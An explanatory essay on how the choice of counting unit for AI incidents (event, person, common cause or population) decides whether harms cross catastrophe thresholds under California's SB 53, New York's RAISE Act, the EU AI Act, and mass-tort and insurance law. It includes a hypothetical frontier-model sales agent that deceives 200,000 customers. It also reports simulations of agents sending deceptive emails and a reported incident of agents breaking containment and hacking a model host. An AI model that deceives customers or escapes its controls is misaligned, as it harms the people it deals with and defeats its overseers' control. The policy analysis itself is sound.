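# How Counting Incidents Affects Which AI Harms Are Classed as Catastrophic

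## What an incident count is and why it can change a classification

An AI incident is a harmful or nearly harmful event that an AI system contributed to and that a law, an insurer or a database treats as one item. Legislators impose certain duties only for harms they call catastrophic, and they often define these harms by a severity threshold, which is a number of deaths or an amount of loss. If the threshold applies to each incident separately, someone has to decide which harms belong to the same incident. That can be hard with AI systems because one model may serve thousands of businesses at once, and the same fault may hurt their customers in different places and different months.

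Existing definitions of an AI incident don't settle how many incidents to count. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two of them. The AI Incident Database, a public archive whose editors enter cases by hand, defines an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs its own incident monitor, allows "an event, circumstance or series of events", so a series of three crashes or three thousand could count as one incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list two related questions as unsolved. They ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model when it falls on many people or comes from many separate deployments.

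A rule's counting unit is what it counts as one, such as an event, an injured person, a cause, or a population over a period. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes a tension between recording a single umbrella event and recording a distinct incident for each family. The database holds the scandal as one entry, number 101. Entering each family separately would make the total number of incidents much larger without changing the harm to the families.

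### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, 400 firms use a sales agent built on a single frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The agent talks to customers and closes deals unsupervised. Over five months, it cheats 500 customers of each firm out of $6,000 each, for example by describing features the product does not have. In total, 200,000 customers lose $1.2 billion.

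| Counting unit | Incidents | Loss in each | Above $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured person | 200,000 | $6,000 | No |
| Event (each firm's use of the agent) | 400 | $3 million | No |
| Common cause (the model's fault) | 1 | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Population over a period | None: a rate per million customers | Does not apply | Needs a threshold of its own |

Suppose a law classes harm as "catastrophic" only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses, the threshold in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archive copy of the state's frontier AI statute. Of the three ways to count incidents, only counting by cause produces an incident above that threshold, even though customers lose the same amount under all three.

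When incidents are counted by firm, the loss per incident is less than 1/300 of the threshold, so the classification would stay the same even if an assessor had underestimated the losses a hundredfold. Counting by cause makes the classification much more sensitive to error. If each customer had lost $4,900 instead of $6,000, the total would have stayed below $1 billion. For most of the plausible range of losses, the choice of unit matters more than the accuracy of the measurement.

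The population measure divides the harm by the number of people in a population, without counting incidents. If the 400 firms had 50 million customers in total, the agent cheated 4,000 customers per million over the five months, and the average loss across all customers was $24. A threshold stated in dollars per incident can't be applied to these figures, so a regulator who preferred this measure would have to say what rate is too high.

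Simulations provide some evidence that such an agent could behave this way, but they don't support the figures. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails that AI agents sent one another while running competing vending businesses for a simulated year. The agents ran on 13 frontier models, and their instructions told them to operate profitably but neither encouraged nor prohibited deception. The researchers' classifier marked 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly because they made factual claims that conflicted with the simulator's logs. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) also reports strategic deception by bargaining agents in simulation, and warns of the risk when developers train and deploy agents to maximise financial gain.

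These experiments involved no real customers. The vending results also suggest that a real case would be less clear-cut than the invented one. About a quarter of the individual agents' year-long runs contained no misaligned email, and the odds of such an email were 1.58 times as high when stock was low. Circumstances at each firm might therefore matter as well as the model, and a developer's lawyers could use this to dispute a claim that all 200,000 losses came from a single fault.

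### Common causes, correlated failures and diffuse harm

A common cause is a single source of many separate harms, such as the sales agent's readiness to deceive. People worry about common causes in AI largely because of how the market is structured. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a few general-purpose models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one of these models can spread to every application that depends on it.

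Correlated failures tend to happen together because the systems share a component or a cause. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal treatment of the idea to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that even when each decision-maker benefits from adopting the same scoring rule, the group can do worse than it would with noisier, independent judgments, because its members make the same mistakes. Such failures can be sudden and very large, as in the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar heuristics acted in unison and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites the crash as a forerunner of the synchronised errors it reports among language-model agents in simulated markets. Almost anyone would count the Flash Crash as one incident, since it had a date and a place.

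Diffuse harm is harm spread so thinly over people, places or months that no single case looks grave. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) suggest, for example, that repeated reassurance, recurring biases in decisions and growing personal profiles in conversational AI may narrow a person's views or weaken independent judgment "without a single clearly harmful event". Their position paper presents these as mechanisms to investigate rather than harms already shown. As in these examples, diffuse harm often has no single moment that its victims share.

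Correlation concerns why failures happen together, while diffuseness concerns how the harm is distributed, so a case can have both properties, as the sales agent case does. If a faulty update had instead led the agent to take $6,000 from each of the same 200,000 customers in one night, most observers would probably call that a single incident costing $1.2 billion. When the same model causes the same losses over five months and across 400 firms, anyone who calls them a single incident has to argue for it.

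Diffuse harm may also lack a common cause. If many different chatbots each leave some of their users slightly more isolated, for reasons that vary by user, counting by cause will group these harms no better than counting by event. Only a population-wide measurement could detect the harm.

### Three jobs of a count

An incident count can trigger legal duties. Under California's statute, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The count also affects how a loss is split between insurer and customer, because the insurer applies the policy's limit and deductible to each unit defined in the policy.

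Counts also affect which harms get attention. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the AI Incident Database's total for 2025 as 362, up from 233 the year before, and presents the rise as a headline finding. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* sets that total alongside the OECD monitor's figure of 435 for one month at the start of 2026. The monitor groups news reports, while the database's editors pick and describe cases themselves, so the gap between the two totals reflects method more than the amount of harm.

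*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged records from both sources and a third database into 9,001 incidents. It counted each harmful event or ongoing episode, together with any lawsuits that followed, as one incident. Under that rule, the sales agent could well count as one incident, with the same weight as the exchange in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

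The best unit for one purpose may be a poor one for another. A cheated customer who wants $6,000 back needs her own claim, which favours counting by person. Counting by cause is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how many faults to repair, because 200,000 reports of the same deceit come from one defect.

A duty to report also raises a problem of timing. If the agent's losses build up evenly, they total $240 million a month, and even the count by cause does not reach $1 billion until early in the fifth month. By then the agent has cheated more than 166,000 people. A regulator who wanted a warning would need a much lower threshold, or someone to monitor the rate of losses from the start.

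Sidhu and colleagues find that people who design incident reports do not yet agree on what the reports are for. Some want enough detail for causal analysis, some want only a flag that a case deserves investigation, and some want data that reveals patterns. Until they agree, a single unit for counting incidents seems hard to defend for every purpose, although a legislator might still choose one for simplicity.

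### Other reasons a harm may be left out

The way incidents are counted is only one reason a harm may not be classed as grave. A rule may also exclude a harm because it is of a kind the rule doesn't cover, because its link to the AI system is too weak, or because nobody has the data. It is easy to mistake these exclusions for effects of the count.

California's statute has several such filters. It covers death, serious injury and property loss, so it would not cover an agent that humiliated 200,000 customers without taking their money, however the incidents were counted. It applies only to listed kinds of conduct, among them theft by false pretense with no meaningful human oversight, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. The invented agent works unsupervised and takes money by deceit so that it plausibly passes these filters and its classification depends on the counting unit.

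In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria for international escalation on ten cases. They concluded that such criteria rest on three layers: the data somebody holds, then the definitions of incident and harm, then the triggers. A gap in one layer affects every layer above it. The criteria excluded an alleged ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and a military targeting case because it fell outside the scope of the rules. Counting those cases differently would not have changed either result.

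The unit did matter in their case of the Grok chatbot, whose image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak, at the request of thousands of uncoordinated users. Single images scored low for severity, and the case qualified for escalation only after the researchers assessed the images together. Yet they also report that the case did not reach the "severe" level in any category of harm on scales with quantified descriptors, because those scales do not capture distress or loss of dignity well. These findings are somewhat at odds. The most likely explanation is that assessing images singly and using those scales both lowered the severity rating, and grouping the images corrected only the first problem.

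Underreporting may affect incident counts more than any other filter. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that incident databases depend on press coverage. Of the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to a company's securities filings, the company reported fewer than 2%. According to *A pragmatic classification framework*, underreporting is so widespread that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a lower bound for most forms of harm. In the invented case, a customer who never notices the deceit is left out of the count, whatever unit is used.

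A real exclusion shows why the filters need separate names. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the episode did not meet the statute's reporting threshold. A hack that injures nobody and destroys little property falls below 50 casualties and $1 billion however one groups it, so this exclusion alone does not show a failure of counting. The test is to hold the facts fixed and change only the unit of counting. If the classification changes, as it does for the sales agent, the count is responsible.

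### Four positions on the counting unit

Those who count by event compare the threshold with the harm from one bounded event and do not add separate events together. This fits what the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), calls the usual sense of catastrophe, "a single decisive event". Those who count by injured person treat each person's harm as a separate case, because people differ in what happened to them, what they lost and how far the product was to blame. Those who count by common cause group all the harm from one source into one unit, however many people or firms are affected and however many months the losses span. Those who measure total harm across a population ask how much harm occurred over a period, and at what rate, without first dividing it into incidents.

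## The single-event rule in AI law

AI laws in California and New York use a single-event rule, which applies the severity threshold to the harm from one incident. Neither law has a provision for adding incidents together. In AGORA's copy of the California statute, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property, "arising from a single incident".

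During that incident, the model must also be doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The definition affects what developers must publish before any harm occurs. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise its assessments of those risks when it releases a model. If a developer foresaw that its model would cheat customers at hundreds of firms, and each firm's losses counted as a separate incident, the developer could leave the danger out of both the framework and the summary.

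Some of the statute's reporting duties don't depend on the threshold. A developer must report any loss of control or theft of model weights that causes even one death or bodily injury. Neither duty covers financial loss, so a developer must report a purely financial harm only if it exceeds $1 billion in one incident, or if the model has also been deceiving the developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

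### Which exclusions come from the count

The sales agent plausibly meets the statute's other criteria, so whether its harm is classed as catastrophic depends on whether the $1.2 billion in losses came from one incident or 400. If other facts were changed, other limits would apply.

If a salesperson at each firm had checked and approved every deal, the agent would have had meaningful human oversight, and the case would fall outside the list of conduct even if all the losses came in one night. The case would probably also fall outside the list if the agent had repeated mistakes in the firms' own product descriptions, because theft by false pretense generally requires a knowing falsehood and an intent to defraud. It is unclear how a court would look for either in a model.

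The limit to property works differently. Imagine that every customer got a prompt refund, but that news of the deceit wiped $5 billion off the firms' share prices. The statute expressly excludes lost equity value, so none of the $5 billion counts. (Other intangible property does count.)

A case can also fall outside the definition on two grounds. If a chatbot's careless advice about drug doses killed 60 people in 60 towns, counting by cause would bring the toll above 50, but the case would still be excluded because careless advice is neither murder nor assault. To include it, a legislator would have to change the list of conduct as well as the counting rule.

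### How the wording changed

The words "single incident" first appeared on their own quite late in the drafting. California's earlier attempt at a frontier AI law was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an early version that covered at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and did not specify the number of incidents. By June 2024, the cyberattack clause covered damage "either in a single incident or over multiple related incidents", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

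A later text, AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), shortened this to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". A separate clause covered crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight if they caused at least $500 million of damage, and it did not require the damage to come from a single incident. The sales agent would plausibly have met that clause early in the third month. Another clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

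Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In the long passage of his veto message that the Assembly committee later reprinted, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, but did not mention how it counted harm.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, introduced an explicit limit. In July 2025, the bill required the harm to affect more than 100 people or exceed $1 billion, and to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to the Assembly committee's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). By September, the bill had lowered the number of people to 50 and dropped the words "scheme, or course of conduct", according to a second committee analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

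These changes widened the definition in some respects and narrowed it in others. A cyberattack that killed 70 hospital patients in one night would meet the final definition but not the July one. The July wording would probably have covered a fraud that one model carried out through 400 firms over five months, because it looks very much like a course of conduct, but it is doubtful that the final wording does. Over the same period, legislators removed financial damage from the trigger for loss of control. This made the threshold more important for financial harm at the same time as it became harder for scattered losses to meet.

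New York went through a similar change. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Policy analyst Justine Gluck's summary of that version, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, contains no single-incident wording. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the definition with California's. In an updated comparison, Gluck describes the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk as identical.

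| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage or loss | Words about counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Mass casualties | At least $500 million | "Multiple related incidents" allowed for cyberattacks; no limit for autonomous crimes |
| SB 1047, later text | Mass casualties | At least $500 million | "Series of cyberattacks" allowed; no limit for autonomous crimes |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | None in Gluck's summary |
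| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident" |
| RAISE Act, 2026 amendment | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Single incident" |

The July and September analyses don't explain why "scheme, or course of conduct" was removed, and the findings at the head of the statute don't mention the removal. The July analysis comes closest, with its remark that the high threshold captures "only the most dire situations", but that remark accompanied wording that still included schemes. The September analysis says opposition concerns led to a long list of changes, including narrowing and refining various definitions, but it gives no reason for this one.

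The drafters may have fitted the definition to the agency receiving incident reports, though the evidence is circumstantial. In July, developers were to report incidents to the Attorney General, whose office regularly deals with fraudulent schemes. By September, the reports were to go to the Office of Emergency Services, which deals with disasters. New York's law weakens this explanation because it uses the same definition but sends reports to the Department of Financial Services. A concession to industry or simple tidying would fit the record about as well.

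California's statute has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's amendment became law on March 27, 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. As of December 2026, developers must therefore report under California's rule and are preparing for New York's. New York will allow them 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. Its maximum penalty for a repeat violation will be $3 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

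### The European approach

The EU AI Act does not require an incident to reach a comparable total. Sidhu and colleagues explain that a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. One person's death is enough, as is serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 sets reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for infrastructure disruption, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms.

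If the careless chatbot came under this article, each of the 60 deaths would be reportable whether or not anyone connected them. However, regulators may receive 60 reports from different places and have to work out for themselves that one model caused the deaths. The word "malfunctioning" may help, because it covers a fault in a model, which can last for months and cause harm in many places.

Counting also affects whether a financial loss is "serious". A loss of $1.2 billion is surely serious harm to property, but a loss of $6,000 may not be. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, which the Act defines by listed uses, so it probably does not cover an ordinary sales agent. The developer of the underlying model could have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office if the Act treats the model as posing systemic risk. The duties on developers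 of such models have applied since August 2025.

Two other definitions in the Act come closer to counting harms collectively. A "systemic risk" is a risk from the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, rights or society that can spread at scale through products built on them. The definition does not require the harm to come from one event. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this most capable group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the California committee's analyses, regulators may also consider other criteria, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users.

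A "widespread infringement" is, broadly, a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms their collective interests in several member states. One part of the definition covers breaches that share features, such as the same unlawful practice, and that the same operator commits in at least three member states at the same time. Article 73's two-day reporting deadline also applies to widespread infringements. The definition thus provides a rule for grouping scattered harms, with no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

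In the sales agent case, whether this part of the definition applies would depend on who the operator was. If the model's developer is the operator behind all the deceptive sales, and the firms are spread over three or more countries, the losses look like one widespread infringement. If each firm is the operator of its own agent, there are 400 operators, and this part of the definition covers only those that trade in at least three countries. Lawyers would argue that question with much the same evidence they would use to argue about the number of incidents.

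The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance. It supports a collective reading of systemic risk, because it lists a model's reach, and harms that compound or cascade, among the features that can help make a risk systemic. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer that signed the code would therefore find it harder to ignore a model's tendency to deceive customers than a developer that followed only California's definition.

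### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Some developers have used much higher thresholds than the legislators. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures as examples of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has relied on levels of dangerous capability rather than a number of deaths.

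At these thresholds, the way incidents are counted doesn't change the result for the sales agent. The losses in that case total $1.2 billion, less than a hundredth of even $200 billion, so treating them all as one incident still leaves the case below the threshold. A company could follow such a framework and never assess a fraud of this size.

OpenAI's framework is more informative about slow harm. To decide which risks to track, the company asked, among other things, whether the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable. This criterion offers a reason to concentrate on sudden events, which the California documents don't. If a harm builds up slowly and people can reverse it, society has time to notice and respond, so preparing in advance is less urgent. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that someone will notice the harm, and in the sales-agent case no single customer or firm sees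 more than a small part of the loss.

### The case for the rule

A developer needs to know when it has to report. An explosion or a cyberattack usually has a date, and its victims and damage are fairly easy to list, but a sum of many small losses has no obvious date. To find the day the sales agent's losses passed $1 billion, the developer would need a running total from 400 firms whose accounts it does not hold. In a letter reprinted in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days even of an ordinary incident. They also asked for a "brightline threshold" in the whistleblower provisions. Industry has an interest in narrow duties, but a developer that faces a penalty for missing a deadline can fairly expect to know when the deadline began.

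Cause is also easier to trace in a single event, because investigators can examine one set of logs and one chain of decisions. The trade groups pointed out that other companies routinely adapt and fine-tune a model after its release, sometimes in ways that increase the risk. Each of 400 firms may have given the agent different instructions, and some may have encouraged hard selling. A rule that added all the losses together would hold the developer responsible for harm that some of its customers helped to cause. The statute partly addresses this concern by requiring the model to contribute materially to the harm, but someone would have to apply that test to each firm separately.

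Another consideration is the purpose of the reports, which go to the Office of Emergency Services. That office can help coordinate a response to an attack on a power grid, but it can do little for a customer who lost $6,000 in the spring. She can still use other laws against fraud, since the statute leaves existing rights and remedies unchanged. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53, which the committee also reprints, describes catastrophic risks partly in terms of "a mass casualty incident", which suggests that at least one developer had such emergencies in mind.

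This argument is weaker when the harm is still going on. The people cheated by the sales agent don't need an ambulance, but somebody has to switch the agent off. It cheats 40,000 people a month, and a report at the end of the second month would come in time to protect 120,000 others.

The best argument for the rule would be about products that very many people use.

Suppose a law classed any product as catastrophic once it had contributed to more than 50 deaths across any number of incidents. If two million cars of one model were each driven 12,000 miles a year on American roads, crashes involving them would kill about 288 people a year at roughly the national average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. That car model would pass the threshold in about nine weeks, even with no defect and an ordinary safety record. Similarly, an AI model with a billion users would pass $1 billion in losses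 if each user lost slightly more than a dollar. A total across all incidents therefore reflects how widely a product is used as much as how dangerous it is, and regulators would have no use for a label that applied to every successful product.

This is a good argument against adding up all the harm from a product, but legislators had other options. The July draft of SB 53 would have added up only the harm from one scheme or course of conduct involving a dangerous capability. It would not have covered the car, because an ordinary crash is not on the list of conduct.

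Adding related harms together solves only part of the problem. An AI sales agent might make a billion sales a year and cheat the customer in one of every thousand, by slightly more than $1,000 each time. Its victims would lose over $1 billion a year, but human salespeople making the same number of sales might do more harm. The calculation probably also needs a time limit, or a comparison with what would have happened without the AI system.

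### The missing provision for related harms

The main objection to the rule is that it has no way to add up harms that plainly belong together, so the classification can depend on facts that have little to do with severity. If one large firm had used the sales agent for all 200,000 customers, counting by firm would give a single incident of $1.2 billion, above the threshold. If two firms had each served half of those customers, the same model, deceit and total losses would count as two incidents of $600 million, and neither would qualify.

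The single-event rule matters more as a faulty model spreads, because for a given total harm, each additional firm using the model makes the average incident smaller. The committee's staff were aware of the danger, and in their September analysis they also warned of systemic failures from flaws in widely used models. A sudden failure across many hospitals might still count as one incident, but a slow one probably would not. Researchers who stress-tested criteria for international escalation found a similar gap.

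The statute's public reporting channel doesn't fill the gap. Anyone may report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but they must explain on the form why the incident qualifies. A customer who lost $6,000 could not do so, and the office may choose not to review reports from the public. Its annual summaries, due from January 2027, will cover only the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.

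### Could a court read "incident" broadly?

A court might solve the problem by treating the whole five months as one incident, and the statute leaves some room for that reading. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the California, New York and EU laws do not define the general term "incident". California's legislators also directed that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", one of which is to alert the public to serious harms from the most advanced systems. The incident must also involve a model "engaging in conduct", which can continue for months.

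The arguments for a narrow reading seem stronger. The legislators wrote "single", and a broad reading gives that word little effect. They also removed "scheme, or course of conduct" from the bill, and courts often treat such a deletion as a sign that the legislature did not want the law to cover what the deleted words described. Wiener's earlier bill had referred to "multiple related incidents", so wording for a broader rule was available. The reporting form also points to a bounded event, since it requires the date of the incident. However, a developer could give the date the conduct began and amend the report later.

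A court would probably group some harms into a single incident. If one attacker used a model to disable 30 hospitals over a weekend with the same malicious code, few judges would count 30 incidents. The sales agent is a harder case because the firms acted independently and the losses continued for five months. Under the present wording, a court would more likely than not decide that it was not a single incident, but judges have disagreed about similar words in insurance contracts, so a developer could not be certain of the result.

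The question may not reach a court soon. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty under the California statute, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of long litigation. An amendment would settle the matter more directly, but California's annual review of the statute's definitions covers only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", not "catastrophic risk". New York's regulators, by contrast, can make rules, as Gluck notes, and from 2028 their annual report must include any changes to the law that they recommend.

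## Counting each injured person separately: mass torts

American injury law counts each injured person separately. A tort is a wrong for which a court can order compensation, and a mass tort is one that injures many people, such as the sale of a dangerous drug. The 60 deaths from the chatbot's careless drug advice would give the families 60 claims. A court could decide each claim without asking whether the deaths were a single incident, although that question would probably matter to the developer's insurers.

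### The case for separate claims

People who use the same product differ in how much they are exposed to it, what they do with it and what they lose. One man may have worked beside an asbestos-lined turbine for a week and another for 20 years. Suppose one customer of the sales agent bought a product because the agent described a feature the product did not have, while another never read the description and would have bought the product anyway. The deceit caused only the first customer's loss.

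Supporters of separate claims argue that a defendant should be liable only for harm it caused to a particular person. Separate claims also protect plaintiffs. Someone with a severe injury and good evidence can refuse a settlement offer that would suit the average victim and take the case to a jury.

This reasoning is strong for deciding compensation but hard to apply to a severity threshold. If each injured person is a separate incident, no incident can include more than one death, so none can meet a threshold of 50 deaths. Anyone who counts by person and still wants a threshold would have to add people together and decide which people to include.

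### From first complaint to settlement

A mass tort begins with individual suits. Each injured person, or the family of someone who has died, files a complaint about that person's injury. Lawyers usually take these cases for a share of the award, so they look for clients with serious injuries.

Judges can group similar suits for the stages before trial. In the federal courts, a panel of judges sends related suits to one judge, an arrangement called multidistrict litigation. California's version is the Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding. The coordinating judge rules once on objections that apply to every suit, and a defendant company's executives can testify once instead of hundreds of times. Lawyers often put the shared allegations in a master complaint, and each plaintiff adds a short form with personal facts. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), the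 judge considered a master complaint together with three short-form complaints.

The plaintiffs then have to prove both general causation, meaning that the product can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation, meaning that it caused each plaintiff's harm. For a drug, population studies might provide evidence of general causation, while the evidence of specific causation would include the patient's dose, medical history and other risk factors.

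Plaintiffs in a mass tort share the question of general causation, so they can all lose on it. In 2022, a federal judge in Florida rejected the plaintiffs' expert evidence that the heartburn drug Zantac could cause cancer, and thousands of claims failed. If plaintiffs win on general causation, each still has to prove that the product caused their own injury (specific causation).

Judges usually pick a few suits for test trials, known as bellwethers. Each verdict decides only the case the jury heard, but lawyers on both sides use it to estimate what the other cases are worth. Most mass torts end in a settlement, but the payments still usually differ from person to person. In Merck's $4.85 billion settlement over the painkiller Vioxx, announced in 2007, each claimant's payment depended on points for the injury, the length of use and other risk factors.

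In a class action, one person or a few people sue on behalf of a group. When they sue for money, the result binds every member who has not opted out. A judge must first certify the class, which requires finding that the questions its members share outweigh those on which they differ. Physical injury cases usually fail this test because specific causation must be shown for each person. In 1997, the US Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposures and illnesses varied so much.

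Coordination requires much less similarity between cases. In a petition published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), lawyers who wanted to coordinate suits over ChatGPT relied on an earlier appeal involving 600 breast-implant cases. The trial judge had refused to coordinate those cases because the implants, warnings, defendants and injuries differed. The appeal court disagreed because the lawyers could still prepare for trial more efficiently together. According to the petition, coordinated cases need not be tried together, or even in the same place. A researcher who counted court proceedings instead of complaints would record the 600 breast-implant cases as one.

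### Asbestos in General Electric's turbines

A company that faces many individual claims may want its insurers to treat them as one. General Electric (GE) took this position in a dispute that reached New York's highest court in 2007. For decades, GE had built steam turbines insulated with other manufacturers' asbestos products, and customers had installed the turbines at more than 22,000 sites. By 2002, people had filed over 400,000 asbestos claims against GE, and its share of each judgment averaged $1,500, as Judge Graffeo recounted in *Appalachian Ins. Co. v General Elec. Co* (2007). About 95% of the claims came from the turbine business.

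The court had to decide what counted as an occurrence, the unit to which an insurance policy applies its limit. GE's primary policies for 1966 to 1986 covered up to $5 million per occurrence in every year but the last, but GE generally had to reimburse the insurer for payments below that limit. This worked much like a retention, the part of each loss that the insured bears itself. GE also had excess policies, which paid only the part of the losses from an occurrence that exceeded the primary limit.

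An average claim was about 1/3,300 of $5 million. If each claim was an occurrence, the excess insurers would never pay, and GE would bear the whole cost. If all the turbine claims in a policy year were one occurrence, GE would bear only the cost up to that year's limit. At the average cost per claim, the turbine claims came to about $570 million. With one occurrence per year, GE would have paid at most about $125 million over the 21 policy years, and the excess insurers would have owed the rest, up to their own limits.

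Until 1992, GE's primary insurer, which GE partly owned, treated each claim as a separate occurrence. After claims rose sharply, the two companies agreed to group them by product. The excess insurers, which had not signed that agreement, contested it in court. GE replied that all the turbine claims came from one negligent act, its failure to warn people about the asbestos.

Graffeo described three ways courts had counted accidents or occurrences. Some courts traced the losses back to a single original cause, and others counted one accident per injured person. New York had used the third method, the "unfortunate event" test, since 1959. Under this test, a judge first identifies the incident that made the insured party liable, then asks whether such incidents were close together in time and place and whether they formed one unbroken chain of causes.

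Two earlier New York cases show how the test works. In one, two walls at neighbouring buildings collapsed almost an hour apart in the same rainstorm, and the court counted two accidents. In the other, a car hit an oncoming vehicle, bounced off and an instant later hit another more than 100 feet away, and the court counted one accident.

In GE's case, the court decided that the incident was each person's exposure to asbestos. Until then, the missing warning had only the potential to harm someone. People were exposed at different sites, at different times and for different periods, so the court held that there were multiple occurrences, even assuming the exposures had a common cause. The excess insurers therefore did not have to contribute to claims below the primary limit.

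Graffeo denied that New York had adopted a rule of counting by person, although this looks like one. She wrote that a court might still group some or all of the claims when a series of explosions or an accidental chemical release injures many people. Five years later, according to JD Supra, a New York appeals court ruled that even asbestos claims are not automatically separate occurrences, and that judges must examine both the policy's wording and the facts. Insurers and their customers can also agree on an aggregation clause, which defines when several claims count as one.

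Under the New York test, each deceptive sale in the sales agent case would probably count as an incident. The sales were scattered across firms and months, so a court might well find 200,000 separate occurrences. If a faulty update had caused all these sales in one night, their closeness in time would favour grouping them, but the distance between the customers would count against grouping, so the outcome would be hard to predict.

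GE wanted a single large occurrence, whereas a developer under California's AI statute would usually prefer many small incidents. Insurers can also differ over the count. Law Journal Newsletters (2010) explains that when a primary policy pays from the first dollar, counting separate occurrences may make the primary insurer pay more, while counting one makes it more likely that excess insurers will have to contribute. The GE decision is weak evidence of how a safety regulator should count, because each party has a financial reason to favour a particular count and the judge is interpreting a contract.

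### One model, many conversations

The asbestos claims differed largely because people had worked in different places. Claims over AI can also differ because the same system may treat each user differently. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued in 2026 that subjecting many people to one AI system makes their legal claims more alike, though personalised output reduces that similarity.

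He illustrates the first effect with a suit against Wal-Mart. In 2011, the US Supreme Court refused to let women who worked there sue as a class for discrimination, partly because so many local managers had made the decisions about them. If Wal-Mart had used one algorithm for those decisions, experts could have tested it for bias, and the result would have been relevant to every woman's claim.

But a shared algorithm does not settle the question. Tenants have sued over RealPage's pricing software, which recommends rents to many landlords. The defendants argue that each landlord was free to reject the recommendations, while the plaintiffs say the company enforced them like the rules of a cartel. The firms that used the sales agent could make an argument similar to the defendants' about their own instructions to it.

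The second effect can arise when, for example, an investment firm replaces a web page with a chatbot. Everyone who visited the page read the same words, but each customer has a different conversation with the chatbot. Even customers who ask the same question may get different answers, because developers usually build some randomness into language models. If the customers sue over misleading statements, a judge may have to examine each conversation. Wilf-Townsend cautions against exaggerating this problem, since human advisers also tell different customers different things. Personalisation creates a new obstacle only when the AI replaces something more uniform.

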